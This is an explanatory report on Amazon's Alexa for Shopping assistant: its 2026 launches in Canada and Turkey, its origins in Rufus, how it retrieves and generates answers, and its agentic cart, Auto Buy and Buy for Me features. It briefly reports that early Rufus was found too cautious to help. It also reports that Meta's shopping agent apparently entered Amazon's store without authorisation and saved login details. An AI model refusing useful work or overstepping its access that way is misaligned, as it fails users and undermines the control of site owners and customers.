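# Amazon's Alexa for Shopping in Canada and Turkey: the November 2026 launches

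## What Amazon launched in Canada and Turkey in November 2026

Alexa for Shopping is an AI shopping assistant in Amazon's shopping app and website. Customers write to it in ordinary sentences, and it can explain products, compare them and, in some countries, add them to the customer's cart. Amazon created it in the United States in May 2026 by combining Rufus, a shopping chatbot, with Alexa+, the generative AI version of its voice assistant Alexa. On 12 November 2026, Amazon announced the assistant in Canada and Turkey.

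*Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported that Amazon would roll out the assistant to all Canadian customers over the following week, on Amazon.ca and in the Amazon Shopping app, where customers open it through an Alexa icon at the bottom of the screen. The assistant is free and doesn't require a Prime membership, an Echo device or the separate Alexa app. Customers do need to sign in to an Amazon account, according to *Amazon launches AI shopping assistant in Canada* (Toneguzzi, 2026), which also lists the Echo Show, Amazon's voice-controlled device with a screen, among the places where the service appears.

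In Turkey the assistant is called Alexa ile Alışveriş, roughly "Shopping with Alexa". Amazon released it there as a beta, which people can use while the company is still testing and extending it. Karahan (2026) reports in *Amazon, alışveriş asistanını Türkiye'de kullanıma sundu* that customers can chat with Alexa in the Turkish mobile app and on amazon.com.tr to research products, compare options and get suggestions that fit their needs. Webrazzi's *Amazon'un yapay zeka destekli alışveriş asistanı "Alexa ile Alışveriş" Türkiye'de kullanıma sunuldu* (2026), published the same day, describes the same uses.

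Three days later, Temür (2026) wrote in *Amazon’un alışveriş asistanı Alexa Türkiye’de* that Amazon had opened the beta to all its customers in Turkey. In September, Amazon had begun a similar beta in the United Arab Emirates with selected customers only, and said it was free to anyone in that group who signed in. A charge in Turkey would therefore be surprising, though Amazon's terms may differ between countries.

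### The shop, the membership and the devices

Amazon sells its own goods and charges other businesses a fee to sell theirs on the same site. When it opened its Turkish store in 2018, it said that more than 20,000 small and medium-sized businesses worldwide had each passed $1 million in sales on Amazon during the previous year. A page of dog treats can list Amazon's own stock next to products from companies that compete with it and with one another, and some sellers pay for a higher position. When Amazon's assistant recommends one bag of treats over another, it shifts sales among these sellers, and Amazon earns money whichever one makes the sale.

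Prime is Amazon's paid membership, which includes free, fast delivery and access to films and television series. Amazon counted more than 150 million members in 19 countries when it brought Prime to Turkey. The Canadian assistant doesn't require Prime, so someone who orders twice a year gets the same tool as a member who orders every week. The occasional customer may find it less useful, since it relies partly on order history and they will have little of it.

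Echo is Amazon's family of voice-controlled devices, and Alexa is the assistant people talk to through them. Some are plain speakers. Others, such as the Echo Show 8, add a screen, which Amazon presents as a place to glance at the family calendar, reminders or photos. Amazon has connected conversations on Echo devices with those in its shopping assistant. Its US help page, *About Alexa for Shopping*, describes a single assistant that remembers the logged-in profile's earlier conversations on the website, in the app and on Echo devices. The connection exists in Canada too. In an example Blake passes on from Amazon, a customer asks Alexa on an Echo to remember a birthday, and the shopping assistant can later suggest gifts that will arrive in time.

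Such conversations depend on a language model, an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. That training lets it interpret and answer sentences nobody has typed before. Alexa+ runs on a new large language model and supports both English and French, according to iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (2026). A language model on its own has no access to current prices or customers' past orders, so other software has to retrieve them before the model writes its answer. If that software retrieves the wrong product, the answer will be wrong but read just as smoothly.

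### Searching, answering and acting

Coverage of the launches often uses the word "agentic", which is easier to understand from an example than from a definition. In its US announcement, Amazon suggested that customers try the request "add my regular dog treats", and it gave Canadians the same example in November. A search box, a chatbot and an agentic assistant would each handle this request quite differently.

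A search box that works purely by keywords compares the words a customer types with the words in product listings and returns a ranked page of matches. For this request, it will find dog treats, probably hundreds of them, but it can't follow the instruction "add", and "my" matches nothing useful. "Regular" may make the results worse, because some listings use the word for a size or a flavour, and those could rank higher. The customer then has to scroll to find the right bag, or check which one it was in their old orders, and put it in the cart by hand.

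A chatbot's language model interprets the request as a reference to something the customer has bought before. If the software doesn't supply the order history, the chatbot can at best ask which brand the customer means. If it does, the chatbot can name the product, its current price and the date of the last order. The customer can then ask, without starting again, whether the same maker has a chicken-free version. But a chatbot that can only reply with text can't add the product to the cart.

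iPhone in Canada describes an agentic assistant as one that can handle multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, and says Alexa+ could, for example, book restaurants for Canadians through OpenTable. To reorder the dog treats, the assistant has to recognise that the customer wants a repeat purchase, search their past orders, find the treats they buy repeatedly and add them to the cart. The customer then taps to check out and pay.

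That tap matters because the product in the cart may be the wrong one. A household may have two dogs on different diets, or a smaller bag may have replaced the usual one at the same price. Customers can easily skip a wrong product in search results, but they will pay for one in the cart if they don't check it first, and the function's main appeal is that they no longer have to look very closely.

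Some functions in the United States remove the pause. The assistant can buy an item automatically when it reaches a price the customer has set. Another function, Buy for Me, completes an entire purchase from certain other online shops with the customer's usual address and credit card. With automatic buying, the customer agrees in advance and is charged later, perhaps after forgetting the instruction. Filling a cart and spending money both count as agentic, but spending money requires much more trust. Blake notes that Google launched direct checkout in its AI services for Canadians earlier in November.

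eWeek's *Amazon Debuts ‘Alexa for Shopping’ with Price Tracking, Product Comparisons* describes Rufus as mainly helping people discover products and answering their questions, and Alexa for Shopping as more personal and more agentic. This is fair as a description of emphasis, but Rufus could already put items in a cart for the customer to review before checkout, according to Amazon's account of its features, so the 2026 merger extended an ability Rufus had.

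Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported that US customers could now type questions into the main search bar instead of opening a separate chatbot. The software tries to recognise whether the customer has typed a question or a product name, and responds accordingly. Someone who has never deliberately opened an AI assistant may therefore end up using one.

Headlines use "agentic" even more loosely. MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026) covers cart filling, but also AI overviews and product comparisons, which only inform. A more useful test is whether the exchange changed anything on the customer's behalf, such as adding an item to the cart or placing an order. If it only produced text to read, the assistant answered rather than acted. A few functions fall in between. For example, Amazon's "Update Me When" feature for US customers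 keeps checking Amazon and the wider web after the conversation ends and sends a notification about news such as a product launch, but it doesn't buy anything.

In November 2026, Amazon made Alexa for Shopping generally available in Canada with several agentic functions, including filling a cart and reordering past purchases. In Turkey, it launched a beta that the Turkish press described as a tool for research, comparison and recommendations.

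The gap may not last. Amazon had described its earlier beta in the Emirates in much the same terms and called it a first step, to be followed by a more personalised assistant and closer links to Alexa devices. Similar additions seem likely in Turkey, but the plan for the Emirates is weak evidence of when they would arrive.

### From Rufus to the November launches

Alexa for Shopping is a new name for products with a longer history, and Canadians had used both of its components before it arrived.

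- 2024: Amazon rolled out Rufus, a date given in Engadget's *Amazon made a version of Alexa just for shopping*. It reached Canada the same year.
- February 2025: Amazon announced Alexa+, according to T3's *Alexa Plus is now your personal shopper on Amazon too*. Some Canadians got early access that autumn.
- 13 May 2026: Amazon joined Rufus and Alexa+ in the United States under the name Alexa for Shopping.
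- June 2026: Amazon opened Alexa+ to all Canadians.
- September 2026: Amazon began a beta of Alexa for Shopping with selected customers in the United Arab Emirates.
- 12 November 2026: Amazon announced Alexa for Shopping in Canada and the beta in Turkey.

In May 2026 Amazon said that Rufus had helped more than 300 million customers during 2025. In September it reported more than 350 million users of Alexa for Shopping over the previous twelve months, a total that must include Rufus users because the new name was only about four months old. The Canadian announcement in November raised the figure to more than 400 million, but Toneguzzi describes these as customers who had used "AI-powered shopping assistance" over the past year, which may be a wider category.

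Use has very probably grown, and it is large however the figures are read. But the changing labels make it hard to tell how fast it has grown, and user counts do not separate people who delegate their weekly order from people who once asked where a parcel was.

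## Rufus, Amazon's first AI shopping assistant, 2024 to early 2026

Amazon announced Rufus on 1 February 2024 and released it first as a beta to a small group of US customers, in the mobile app only. Rufus became available to all US customers on 12 July, according to Marketplace Pulse, an online retail analysis firm. The Canadian beta began with selected customers on 29 October, as Chain Store Age's *Amazon pilots 'Rufus' generative AI shopping assistant in Canada* (2024) reported. By then customers in the United States, Britain and India had asked Rufus tens of millions of questions. Amazon later opened it to everyone in Canada, in the app and on desktop computers.

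Amazon built Rufus for questions that a search box handles badly, such as what to look for in a pair of headphones. One of Amazon's launch examples was "what do I need for cold weather golf?", which matches no single product. A useful answer covers base layers, jackets and gloves, which a customer using a search box has to think of and look for separately. Customers could also ask on a product's page whether a jacket was machine washable, instead of looking through reviews for the answer.

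The size of Amazon's catalogue adds to the problem. By Amazon's comparison, a physical store might stock five to ten coffee makers, while Amazon's website carries hundreds of millions of products, including far more coffee makers than anyone will look through. Amazon had also been using AI in its ordinary search bar to infer what people wanted, so by late 2025 the difference between Rufus and ordinary search had narrowed. Rufus mainly added explanations and let shoppers ask follow-up questions.

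### How Rufus answered a question

Amazon described the system piecemeal in engineering posts from 2024 and 2025, and changed it during that time. Several of the posts also promote chips and cloud services that Amazon sells, so their comparisons with unnamed alternatives deserve some caution. DEJAN's *Rufus*, a marketing firm's blog post, lists what Amazon hasn't published, including the size of its custom model and how it ranks retrieved material and chooses among models. The main steps are clear enough, though, and one of Amazon's sample questions, "Does this blender crush ice?", shows how they fit together.

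When a customer viewing a blender asks Rufus a question about "this", a model called the query planner has to interpret the question before any reply can start. Amazon's *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic* explains that the planner classifies what the customer typed, whether a few keywords or a full sentence, and helps the system retrieve suitable material. Here it should recognise that "this" means the blender on the screen and that the customer wants a fact about it rather than a list of other blenders.

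The system then looks for that fact. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* names three main sources: the product catalogue, customer reviews, and the questions and answers that shoppers post on product pages. Rufus could also send requests to the store's internal software, and Amazon fed in results from its product search. For the blender, the system might collect the seller's description, a dozen reviews that mention ice and an old answer from another owner. It then gives this text and the question to a language model. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

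Amazon had already trained its model on the same catalogue, reviews and shoppers' answers, but training ends on a particular date. If a manufacturer fits a weaker motor after that date and the seller updates the listing, only retrieval will pick up the change.

By November 2025, Amazon was also retrieving material from publications such as The New York Times, Good Housekeeping and Vogue. It had added a tool that searches the web and cites the pages it finds. Amazon said the tool had "significantly reduced answer defects" but gave no figure. According to the same account, when a question was plainly about past orders, the system gave the model the order history at the start, which saved a step and made the result more predictable. In other cases, the model could retrieve more information partway through, for example from a live database of prices or stock.

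In 2024 a single custom model wrote Rufus's replies. Amazon had first considered existing models, but most did poorly on its shopping tests, and others were larger, slower and more expensive. But each round of training a custom model could take weeks or months, while other developers kept releasing more capable models. By November 2025 Rufus therefore also used Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Software called a router chose among the models for each question. A small, fast model could look up a drill's wattage, while planning a camping trip required more reasoning and perhaps a web search.

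The router would probably send the blender question to a small model. That makes sense if the listing answers the question, but reviewers may disagree about the ice, which would make it harder to answer. A router that considered only the question's wording would miss this. Amazon hasn't published enough about its router to show whether it has that weakness.

The chosen model writes its reply one token (a unit of text such as a word or punctuation mark) at a time, including formatting instructions that control how the parts of the answer appear on the screen. Other software then fills in data from Amazon's internal systems, a step the engineers call hydration. A price inserted this way comes from a database, not from the model's prediction of what a product usually costs.

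Customers can then rate the answer thumbs up or thumbs down and add a comment. Amazon uses these ratings for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rated well. It also used a language model to grade answers for accuracy, and tracked how quickly replies arrived, how often customers came back and how many messages each conversation took.

These signals have limits. A customer can tell right away whether the reply about the blender was clear, but won't know whether it was true until the blender arrives, and few people will go back to the chat to report a mistake. A long conversation could mean that the customer was interested, or that they needed several attempts to get an answer.

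### Keeping replies fast

According to an industry anecdote that Marketplace Pulse repeated, every additional 100 milliseconds of delay cost Amazon 1% of its sales. Amazon acknowledged that a full reply from Rufus could take several seconds, and it concentrated on shortening the wait before the first words appeared. Rufus streams its answer, so customers can read the beginning while the model is still generating the rest. During Prime Day 2024, one of Amazon's largest sales events, 99% of requests received their first response in less than a second.

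The reply can't begin until the query planner has finished, so streaming doesn't shorten the planning step. Amazon allowed the planner 300 milliseconds. A language model normally produces each token with a separate pass through the whole network, which is slow, so the engineers added small layers that predict several upcoming tokens at once. The system keeps the predictions that fit together, so one pass can yield several tokens. Amazon reported that this method, called parallel decoding, doubled the speed of text generation and halved its cost.

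Rufus also used continuous batching to share server capacity among many customers. In this method, a new request starts as soon as any reply in the batch is complete. In the simplest arrangement, a server answers a whole batch before accepting more requests, so one long comparison of espresso machines can delay many short questions. Amazon sent each request to the server with the fewest unfinished ones, which it said increased capacity fivefold over an earlier baseline.

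For Prime Day, Amazon ran Rufus on more than 80,000 of its own AI chips in three regions and generated an average of 3 million tokens a minute. In its account of the query planner, Amazon reports "millions of queries per minute" at the same event, which is hard to reconcile with that average. If a typical reply contained 200 tokens, 3 million tokens would be only 15,000 replies a minute. The difference between a peak and an average may explain part of the gap. The planner may also have examined ordinary keyword searches that Rufus never answered. Amazon later developed a way to run a more complex version of the custom model across several machines.

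### Where errors enter

Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent an answer, but it passes on any errors in the source material. If a seller pasted the description of a stronger blender onto the page of a cheaper version, Rufus could find the right page, summarise it faithfully and still wrongly tell the customer that the cheaper blender crushes ice. Tom's Guide's *Amazon’s AI chatbot is here to make Prime Day shopping easier* warned that Rufus summarises existing data and that its answers inherit any faults in that data.

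Reviews are riskier still. Hadero (2024) pointed out in *E-commerce sites want AI bots to make holiday shopping easier* that the reviews Rufus draws on include fake ones, which people post to raise or lower a product's sales. Honest reviews can mislead too. A customer who praises the blender for handling ice may mention adding two cubes to a jug full of milk, but a one-sentence summary may leave that out. Nicole Greene, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, told Hadero that it was unclear how Amazon and other companies weighted reviews against other information. A customer therefore can't easily tell whether "yes, it crushes ice" is based on 200 reviews or on one.

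The model can also add a false detail when every source is correct. If a blender's listing doesn't give the motor's power, the model may still write that a 1,200-watt motor crushes ice easily, because descriptions of similar blenders often contain phrases like that. The error is hard to spot because the rest of the sentence may be true and the number looks like it came from a specification sheet. Hydration prevents such errors in the prices and other data that software inserts from a database, but not in the sentences around them.

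Even inserted data can be wrong. In late 2024, an Associated Press reporter asked Rufus for a price comparison on a popular skin serum, and it showed the price before the discount instead of the current one. Amazon's records presumably contained both prices, so the system most likely fetched or displayed the wrong one, though nobody outside Amazon could confirm that from the reply.

### What reviewers found in 2024

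Rufus did best on questions about one product. GeekWire tested the beta by asking for a trainer, a stand that turns a road bike into an exercise bike, to fit a Raleigh Cadent 2. Rufus correctly worked out the wheel size from the bike's name and suggested compatible trainers. Later in the conversation, the reporter asked about other trainers. Rufus replied that it didn't have enough information about the bike, and repeating the make and model didn't help.

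Axios' *Prompt* (2024) found similar unevenness in March. When asked what to keep in mind when buying a washing machine, Rufus explained capacity, noise and energy efficiency, but when asked the same question about an ice maker, it only showed a row of ice makers to buy. Amazon's catalogue surely had enough information to explain what matters in an ice maker, so Rufus more likely misinterpreted the question. Axios also noted that customers couldn't turn Rufus off, although they could dismiss each reply.

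Rufus was weaker at choosing among many products. The Washington Post's reviewer tested it in March and found it "mostly useless" and at best slightly better than an ordinary search, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *We tested Amazon’s new shopping chatbot. It’s not good*. That summer, Marketplace Pulse asked Rufus for the best winter cycling gloves and got links to product searches that it could have typed itself. Rufus didn't recommend particular gloves, and it couldn't identify the cheapest batteries for a remote control or state the price of the product on the screen. The firm concluded that Amazon had made Rufus too cautious to be very helpful.

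By November the complaint was instead that Rufus recommended specific products, but often poor ones. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong* quotes Juozas Kaziukėnas, the founder of Marketplace Pulse, who asked for gaming televisions and got a list that included other products. When he asked for the cheapest options, Rufus suggested some that weren't the cheapest, and it suggested marathon shoes that "no runner or coach would recommend". A wrong recommendation is arguably worse than a refusal, because customers who get a refusal know they still have to look for themselves.

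Rufus's gift ideas were mostly bland. When an Associated Press reporter wanted a present for their brother, Rufus first suggested a T-shirt, a keychain and an engraved knife. After five minutes of conversation it suggested Barcelona football shirts, which suited the brother better, but it couldn't identify the cheapest seller.

Sellers also complained about Rufus. One coffee seller wrote on Amazon's forum that Rufus had marked bitterness as a positive attribute of the product, although reviewers had hardly ever mentioned it. ConsumerAffairs reported the complaint without checking it against the reviews, so it is better evidence of what sellers worried about than of how often Rufus got products wrong. The worry is reasonable, because a false description can put customers off and the seller may never find out why sales fell.

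These tests cannot provide an error rate because each reviewer asked only a few questions, some chosen to expose weaknesses. The system they tested also ran on an older model than the ones Amazon used a year later. Still, separate reviewers found the same problem with recommendations, and the Washington Post had also found Rufus's advice on cycling gloves poor.

Amazon replied that the technology was at an early stage and encouraged customers to report bad answers, much as it had at launch. It also added some missing features. During the beta, GeekWire had asked Rufus when its next order would arrive and received general advice with a link to the orders page. Once Rufus was available across the United States, Amazon said that customers could ask when their dog treats were arriving or when they had last ordered sunscreen. By December 2024, Amazon had programmed Rufus to ask clarifying questions,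 which should help with gifts in particular, because a request for "a present for my brother" omits most of the details needed to choose one.

By November 2025 Rufus could also show past prices and put products in the cart, which Marketplace Pulse had previously found it couldn't do. There was less evidence that its recommendations had improved. Fortune (2025) wrote that month that shopping bots mostly hadn't yet meaningfully improved shopping. It also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had criticised rivals' shopping agents for poor personalisation and often showing incorrect prices and delivery estimates. A year earlier, reviewers had complained that Rufus gave generic suggestions and a wrong price.

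### Memory, carts and standing instructions

Amazon announced the largest set of additions to Rufus on 18 November 2025 (PPC Land, 2025), saying it had made more than 50 upgrades and other changes. The most general was account memory, which let Rufus use each customer's shopping activity and facts mentioned in conversation to shape later answers. In Amazon's example, a parent has told Rufus about two sons, aged five and eight, who love sports. When the parent later asks for holiday gifts, Rufus can suggest suitable sports books and video games without asking about the children again. For the owner of a golden retriever that sheds, it can emphasise how well a robot vacuum picks up pet hair.

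Memory addresses the complaint about bland gifts, but it introduces new mistakes because people also buy things for relatives, colleagues and one-off events. Buying a gift for one baby shower, for example, could fill a customer's suggestions with nappies. Customers could ask Rufus what shopping information it had stored about them and correct it in ordinary language. This safeguard is sensible, but it only helps people who think to ask. Amazon also planned to extend the memory within months to activity on Kindle, Prime Video and its audiobook service Audible.

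The November announcement also described how Rufus could fill a cart from a photo or a loose description. Customers could photograph a handwritten shopping list (at first only on iPhones), ask for everything they needed for a *Frozen*-themed birthday party, or write "Reorder everything we used to make pumpkin pie last week". Rufus had to infer the pie ingredients, because an order history shows that a household bought butter, eggs and cinnamon, but not which of them went into the pie. Customers could easily remove any wrong items before paying. Rufus could also suggest substitutes for anything out of stock.

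Rufus also gained Auto Buy, which automatically buys a product when it reaches a price the customer has set. According to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, the customer opens the product's page, taps the chat icon and types a request such as "Buy these dumbbells for me when the price falls to $25". Rufus then asks the customer to confirm the price and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". Only Prime members could use Auto Buy when Amazon announced it. A dollar amount is a clearer instruction than "30% off", which depends on the starting price Amazon uses.

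The language model records the customer's instruction, and conventional software then stores the record, checks the price and places the order. This division of labour is good because any misreading by the model happens at the start, while the customer is looking at a confirmation screen, and the model cannot reinterpret the instruction every time the price changes.

When the product reaches the target price, the system completes the purchase within 30 minutes, using the customer's default payment method and delivery address. It notifies the customer, who has 24 hours to cancel free of charge. An instruction stays active for six months unless the customer withdraws it. In that time, a customer could buy the product elsewhere or move without updating the default address, and the cancellation period helps only if they read the notification in time.

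When a customer searched for a brand, Rufus could also show products from other merchants, with either a link to the merchant's site or the Buy for Me button. Buy for Me covered 65,000 products at its launch and more than half a million by late 2025.

In spring 2026 Amazon added recurring tasks to Rufus, according to the Path to Purchase Institute (2026), a trade organisation for retail marketing. Customers could ask Rufus to research products once or on a regular schedule, and to either notify them or add suitable items to the cart. They still had to check the cart and pay.

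## The merger of Rufus and Alexa+ in the United States, May to November 2026

By early 2026 Amazon had two AI assistants that could help people shop. Rufus worked in Amazon's online store. Alexa+ worked mainly on Echo devices and in its own app and website, where it answered general questions, played music, controlled smart home devices and made reservations. It also took spoken requests to find products under a certain price, say whether a food contains peanuts, check out a cart or cancel an order, according to Amazon's help page *Shopping with Alexa+*. Alexa+ at first cost people without Prime $19.99 a month, according to Digital Commerce 360.

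Amazon combined Rufus and Alexa+ on 13 May 2026 and made the shopping part free to anyone with an Amazon account. It drew on Rufus's product knowledge and record of each customer's activity in the store, along with what customers had told Alexa+ elsewhere, such as their preferences, plans and family details. Amazon also put its full store on the Echo Show, where people could browse it by voice or touch.

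Most of the rest would have been familiar to Rufus users. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* found the new assistant very similar in practice, and described it as largely a package of features that Amazon had been testing or gradually releasing for months. MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* reported that Rufus's technology still powered parts of the service, and described the change as mainly one of branding and interface. So the complaints about Rufus's recommendations were still relevant after the name change, although Amazon had changed the underlying models since reviewers made them.

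### Why Amazon dropped the Rufus name

In EcomCrew's *Amazon Retires Rufus and Launches Alexa for Shopping* (2026), Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president of conversational shopping, said Amazon merged the two assistants because they shared no memory, so customers who started shopping on one device had to start again on another. That explains why Amazon connected the assistants, but it could have done so and kept both names.

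Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who had criticised Rufus's product suggestions in 2024, told Modern Retail that the assistants now overlapped so much that separate brands made little sense. He also expected more people to use the tool under the Alexa name, which they already knew. He called the change "a graduation party for Rufus", which Amazon had still been labelling a beta.

Amazon's figures are more consistent with Rufus being merged than with it being discontinued. In February Amazon credited Rufus with nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales, and in April it said that Rufus's monthly users had risen 115% in a year. It also says that customers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, but this is weak evidence that Rufus caused the purchases, because people who ask questions about a product are probably closer to buying it than people who are just browsing.

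Alexa had never been used much for shopping. The Information reported that only 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice in 2018, a figure Amazon disputed. Amazon has since said that customers make three times as many purchases on Alexa+ devices as they did with the original Alexa. That could still be a small number of purchases if the share of owners who bought by voice was originally near 2%.

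### Answers, overviews and comparisons

The most visible change was in the search bar. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that AI answers now appear there by default for some searches. The Next Web's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the search bar as agentic commerce heats up* reported that they appear next to the ordinary product listings, so customers can ignore them. Amazon's examples include "Breville Barista Express vs Pro", a comparison of two coffee machines, and "When did I last order AA batteries?" Customers can check the battery answer against their order history in seconds, but to check the comparison they have to do the work they wanted to avoid and read both product pages.

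AI overviews appear without the customer asking a question. In the app, a short overview above the search results summarizes a product category and what to look for, and other overviews appear on product pages. Some product pages also have a "Why you might like this" link, which explains why the item may suit that customer, but the customer has to ask separately for reasons it may not.

Customers can select several products in the search results and have the assistant compare their features, prices and reviews side by side. They can also press "Compare with Similar" on a product's page, in which case the software chooses the other products. Who chooses the products matters because an accurate comparison can still leave out the best alternative.

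For larger purchases, the assistant can write a shopping guide. If a customer asked what to consider when buying a surfboard, the guide would compare boards using information from Amazon and the wider web, weighted by the assistant's estimate of what matters to that customer. Amazon also added a year of price history, which customers can open from the product page or ask the assistant for.

Customers don't have to approve anything when using these functions, because none of the functions changes anything. A mistake does no harm until the customer acts on it. A customer who does so has roughly the same remedies as anyone who bought the wrong thing. The assistant can help with some of these, since Rufus could already assist with cancellations and returns, guide people through replacing damaged items and connect them to a human representative.

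### Carts and schedules

In the store, the assistant adds items to the cart but leaves checkout to the customer, even when asked to order something. In one of Amazon's examples for Rufus, the request "Order the hiking boots and poles I browsed yesterday" only added the items to the cart.

Similar words may have a different effect when spoken to an Echo. Amazon lists "Buy [item] now" and "Place my order" among the requests Alexa+ accepts, but the help page doesn't specify what confirmation, if any, Alexa+ requires before charging the customer. Now that both assistants are called Alexa, a customer could reasonably expect the same sentence to do the same thing everywhere.

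Scheduled Actions build on the recurring tasks that Amazon had added to Rufus that spring. Customers create one by tapping the "+" icon beside the message bar or by asking. PPC Land describes them as automations that depend on a time or a condition. A time-based action might add children's snacks to the cart every month. Amazon's example of a conditional action adds a sunscreen once its price falls to $10, but only if the customer hasn't bought it in the previous two months.

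The sunscreen request combines a price check with a check of the customer's orders, which an ordinary price alert can't do. The order check presumably covers only Amazon purchases, so the assistant would still add a bottle if the customer had bought one at a pharmacy last week. That is a small problem, because the customer still has to check out. A more likely problem is that carts gradually fill with items customers don't remember requesting, and customers stop reading them carefully.

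Scheduled Actions are easy to confuse with Subscribe & Save, Amazon's older programme of repeat deliveries, in which the customer agrees once and parcels keep coming unless they skip one or cancel. The new assistant can manage these subscriptions too, so a household may have dog food delivered through Subscribe & Save while a Scheduled Action also adds it to the cart.

### Buying at a target price

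Auto Buy, which came from Rufus, is the purchasing feature that involves the customer least. The customer approves a price in advance and has 24 hours to cancel the order. At first only Prime members could use it. Amazon's guide to the assistant, updated on 29 October 2026, describes target-price buying without mentioning that restriction, so Amazon may have dropped it.

Danny Deal Guru's *Amazon's New Auto Buy Feature Automates Your Orders Based on Target Prices*, a post on a deals blog, lists further limits on Auto Buy. The feature buys one unit of an item, covers only products that ship from Amazon's warehouses, and doesn't apply coupons. A customer can have up to 200 active requests. A deals blog isn't a strong source, and Amazon may have changed the rules since. If the post is right, the one-unit limit caps the cost of a single mistake, but 200 requests would be far more than most people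 could remember. An automatic purchase could also cost more than buying the same item by hand on the same day, because coupons don't apply.

Amazon said that customers saved 20% on average with Auto Buy. It didn't say what it compared the purchases with, and a customer who sets a target price will nearly always save compared with the price on the day they set it. The figure also doesn't measure whether customers still wanted the product when it arrived.

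In Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, Will Haire, who runs a marketing agency for online merchants, compared Auto Buy to "handing the casino your credit card" but thought easier checkout would benefit both Amazon and its sellers. Kaziukėnas doubted that many people would find the feature because product listings had no prominent button for it.

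Customers who dislike Auto Buy can use a price alert instead. In one of Amazon's examples for the merged assistant, a parent sets an alert for a laptop in the app. A few days later, their Echo announces that the price has dropped to the target, and the parent tells Alexa to buy it. This takes a few seconds longer than Auto Buy, but the parent decides at the time of purchase, when they know whether they still need a laptop. A price alert seems better for anything expensive, unless the deal is likely to sell out within minutes.

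### Buying from other shops

The assistant can also show products that Amazon doesn't sell. Amazon launched Shop Direct in February 2025 to link to other merchants' websites, and by that November it covered tens of millions of products. A customer who follows an ordinary Shop Direct link buys on the merchant's website. The merchant's page shows the current price and stock, so the customer has a good chance of noticing a mistake in Amazon's listing before paying.

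With Buy for Me, the customer stays in Amazon's app. The Decoder explains that other shops' listings appear among the regular search results with a "Buy for Me" button, and that Amazon's software sends the customer's encrypted payment and shipping details to the other shop. Modern Retail reports that the customer has to approve the purchase first, and contrasts this with Auto Buy. The assistant acts alone only after approval, when it enters the details on the other shop's website, which the customer may never see.

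Mistakes are harder to fix here than anywhere else in the assistant, because the customer orders in Amazon's app but another company sends the parcel. That company handles returns and complaints in many cases, according to ChannelNews' *Amazon Under Fire For Listing Retailers’ Products Without Permission*, and some customers believed they had bought directly from Amazon. If the listing showed the wrong size or an old price, the customer will complain to a shop that didn't write the listing.

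### Retailers who never signed up

Some of these shops didn't know that Amazon was listing their products. Angie Chua, who owns the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, began receiving orders from unfamiliar Amazon-linked email addresses, some for products that were out of stock or discontinued. Amazon's copy of the catalogue was presumably out of date. An agentic assistant using outdated listings can place orders that someone has to cancel and refund, while a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

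Chua posted a video about this on Instagram, and more than 180 small businesses told her they had found their products on Amazon, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Amanda Stewart, founder of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, found 4,000 of her products there. Her shop had received around 16 Buy for Me orders since November. Four merchants besides Chua complained to Modern Retail (2026) about listings they hadn't permitted.

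Sixteen orders for 4,000 products were hardly worth the trouble for either side. The objections were mostly about control. Several retailers had deliberately stayed off Amazon, and Emi Moon, who founded the digital art brand Peachie Kei, told SiliconANGLE that the listings hurt her company's reputation by making it look like an Amazon seller. Brayan Montes-Tarazas, who owns the Denver art company YamzWorld, told WRTV that he was paid for the orders but lost the chance to build a direct relationship with the customers. That relationship can be worth more to a small brand than the first sale because it leads to repeat orders.

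Amazon responded in a statement to EcommerceBytes that it was still testing both programmes, that they helped businesses reach new customers and that it had received positive feedback. It said businesses could opt out by email at any time and that it would remove them promptly. According to one complaint reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, shops cannot opt out at all. This appears to be wrong, because Amazon removed Chua's products after she wrote to it.

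The opt-out is still a poor substitute for asking first, because a shop has to find the listings before it can object. Many of the businesses that contacted Chua seem to have looked only because of her video. Amazon could email a shop before listing its products about as easily as the shop can email Amazon afterwards. It probably doesn't because many shops would never reply, and the selection would be much smaller. When Amazon expanded Shop Direct in 2026, EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard* advised merchants to search for their own brand in the app, keep a copy of any removal request and keep checking.

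Critics also accused Amazon of inconsistency because it was trying to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its own store. *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*, published by IBTimes UK, made the accusation most bluntly. In March 2026 a court blocked Comet, the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity, at Amazon's request. An appeals court overturned the ban in August, and the case is continuing (Coglianese, 2026, *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*). Amazon has since also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, saying that the agent appeared to enter the store without authorisation and save customers' login details.

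Amazon's complaint about stored login details concerns the security of its customers' accounts, and the retailers haven't accused Buy for Me of anything similar. But the critics have a point about permission. In each case, a customer asks an agent to buy something from a shop whose owner doesn't want the agent there, and Amazon supports the owner's objection only when the shop is Amazon's own.

### What the assistant remembers

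The merger mainly added a memory shared between Echo devices and the shopping app. In Amazon's leading example, a family talks to an Echo about a school science fair and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day someone asks in the app for "supplies for my science fair project that we talked about", and the assistant suggests what they need. Rufus couldn't have done this because it had no access to the Echo conversation.

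What customers browse, buy and discuss in the store can also shape Alexa's answers on an Echo, a Fire tablet, a Fire TV, the Alexa app or Alexa.com. Some functions stay separate, so if a customer asks the shopping assistant to set a timer or turn on the lights, it may send them to another version of Alexa.

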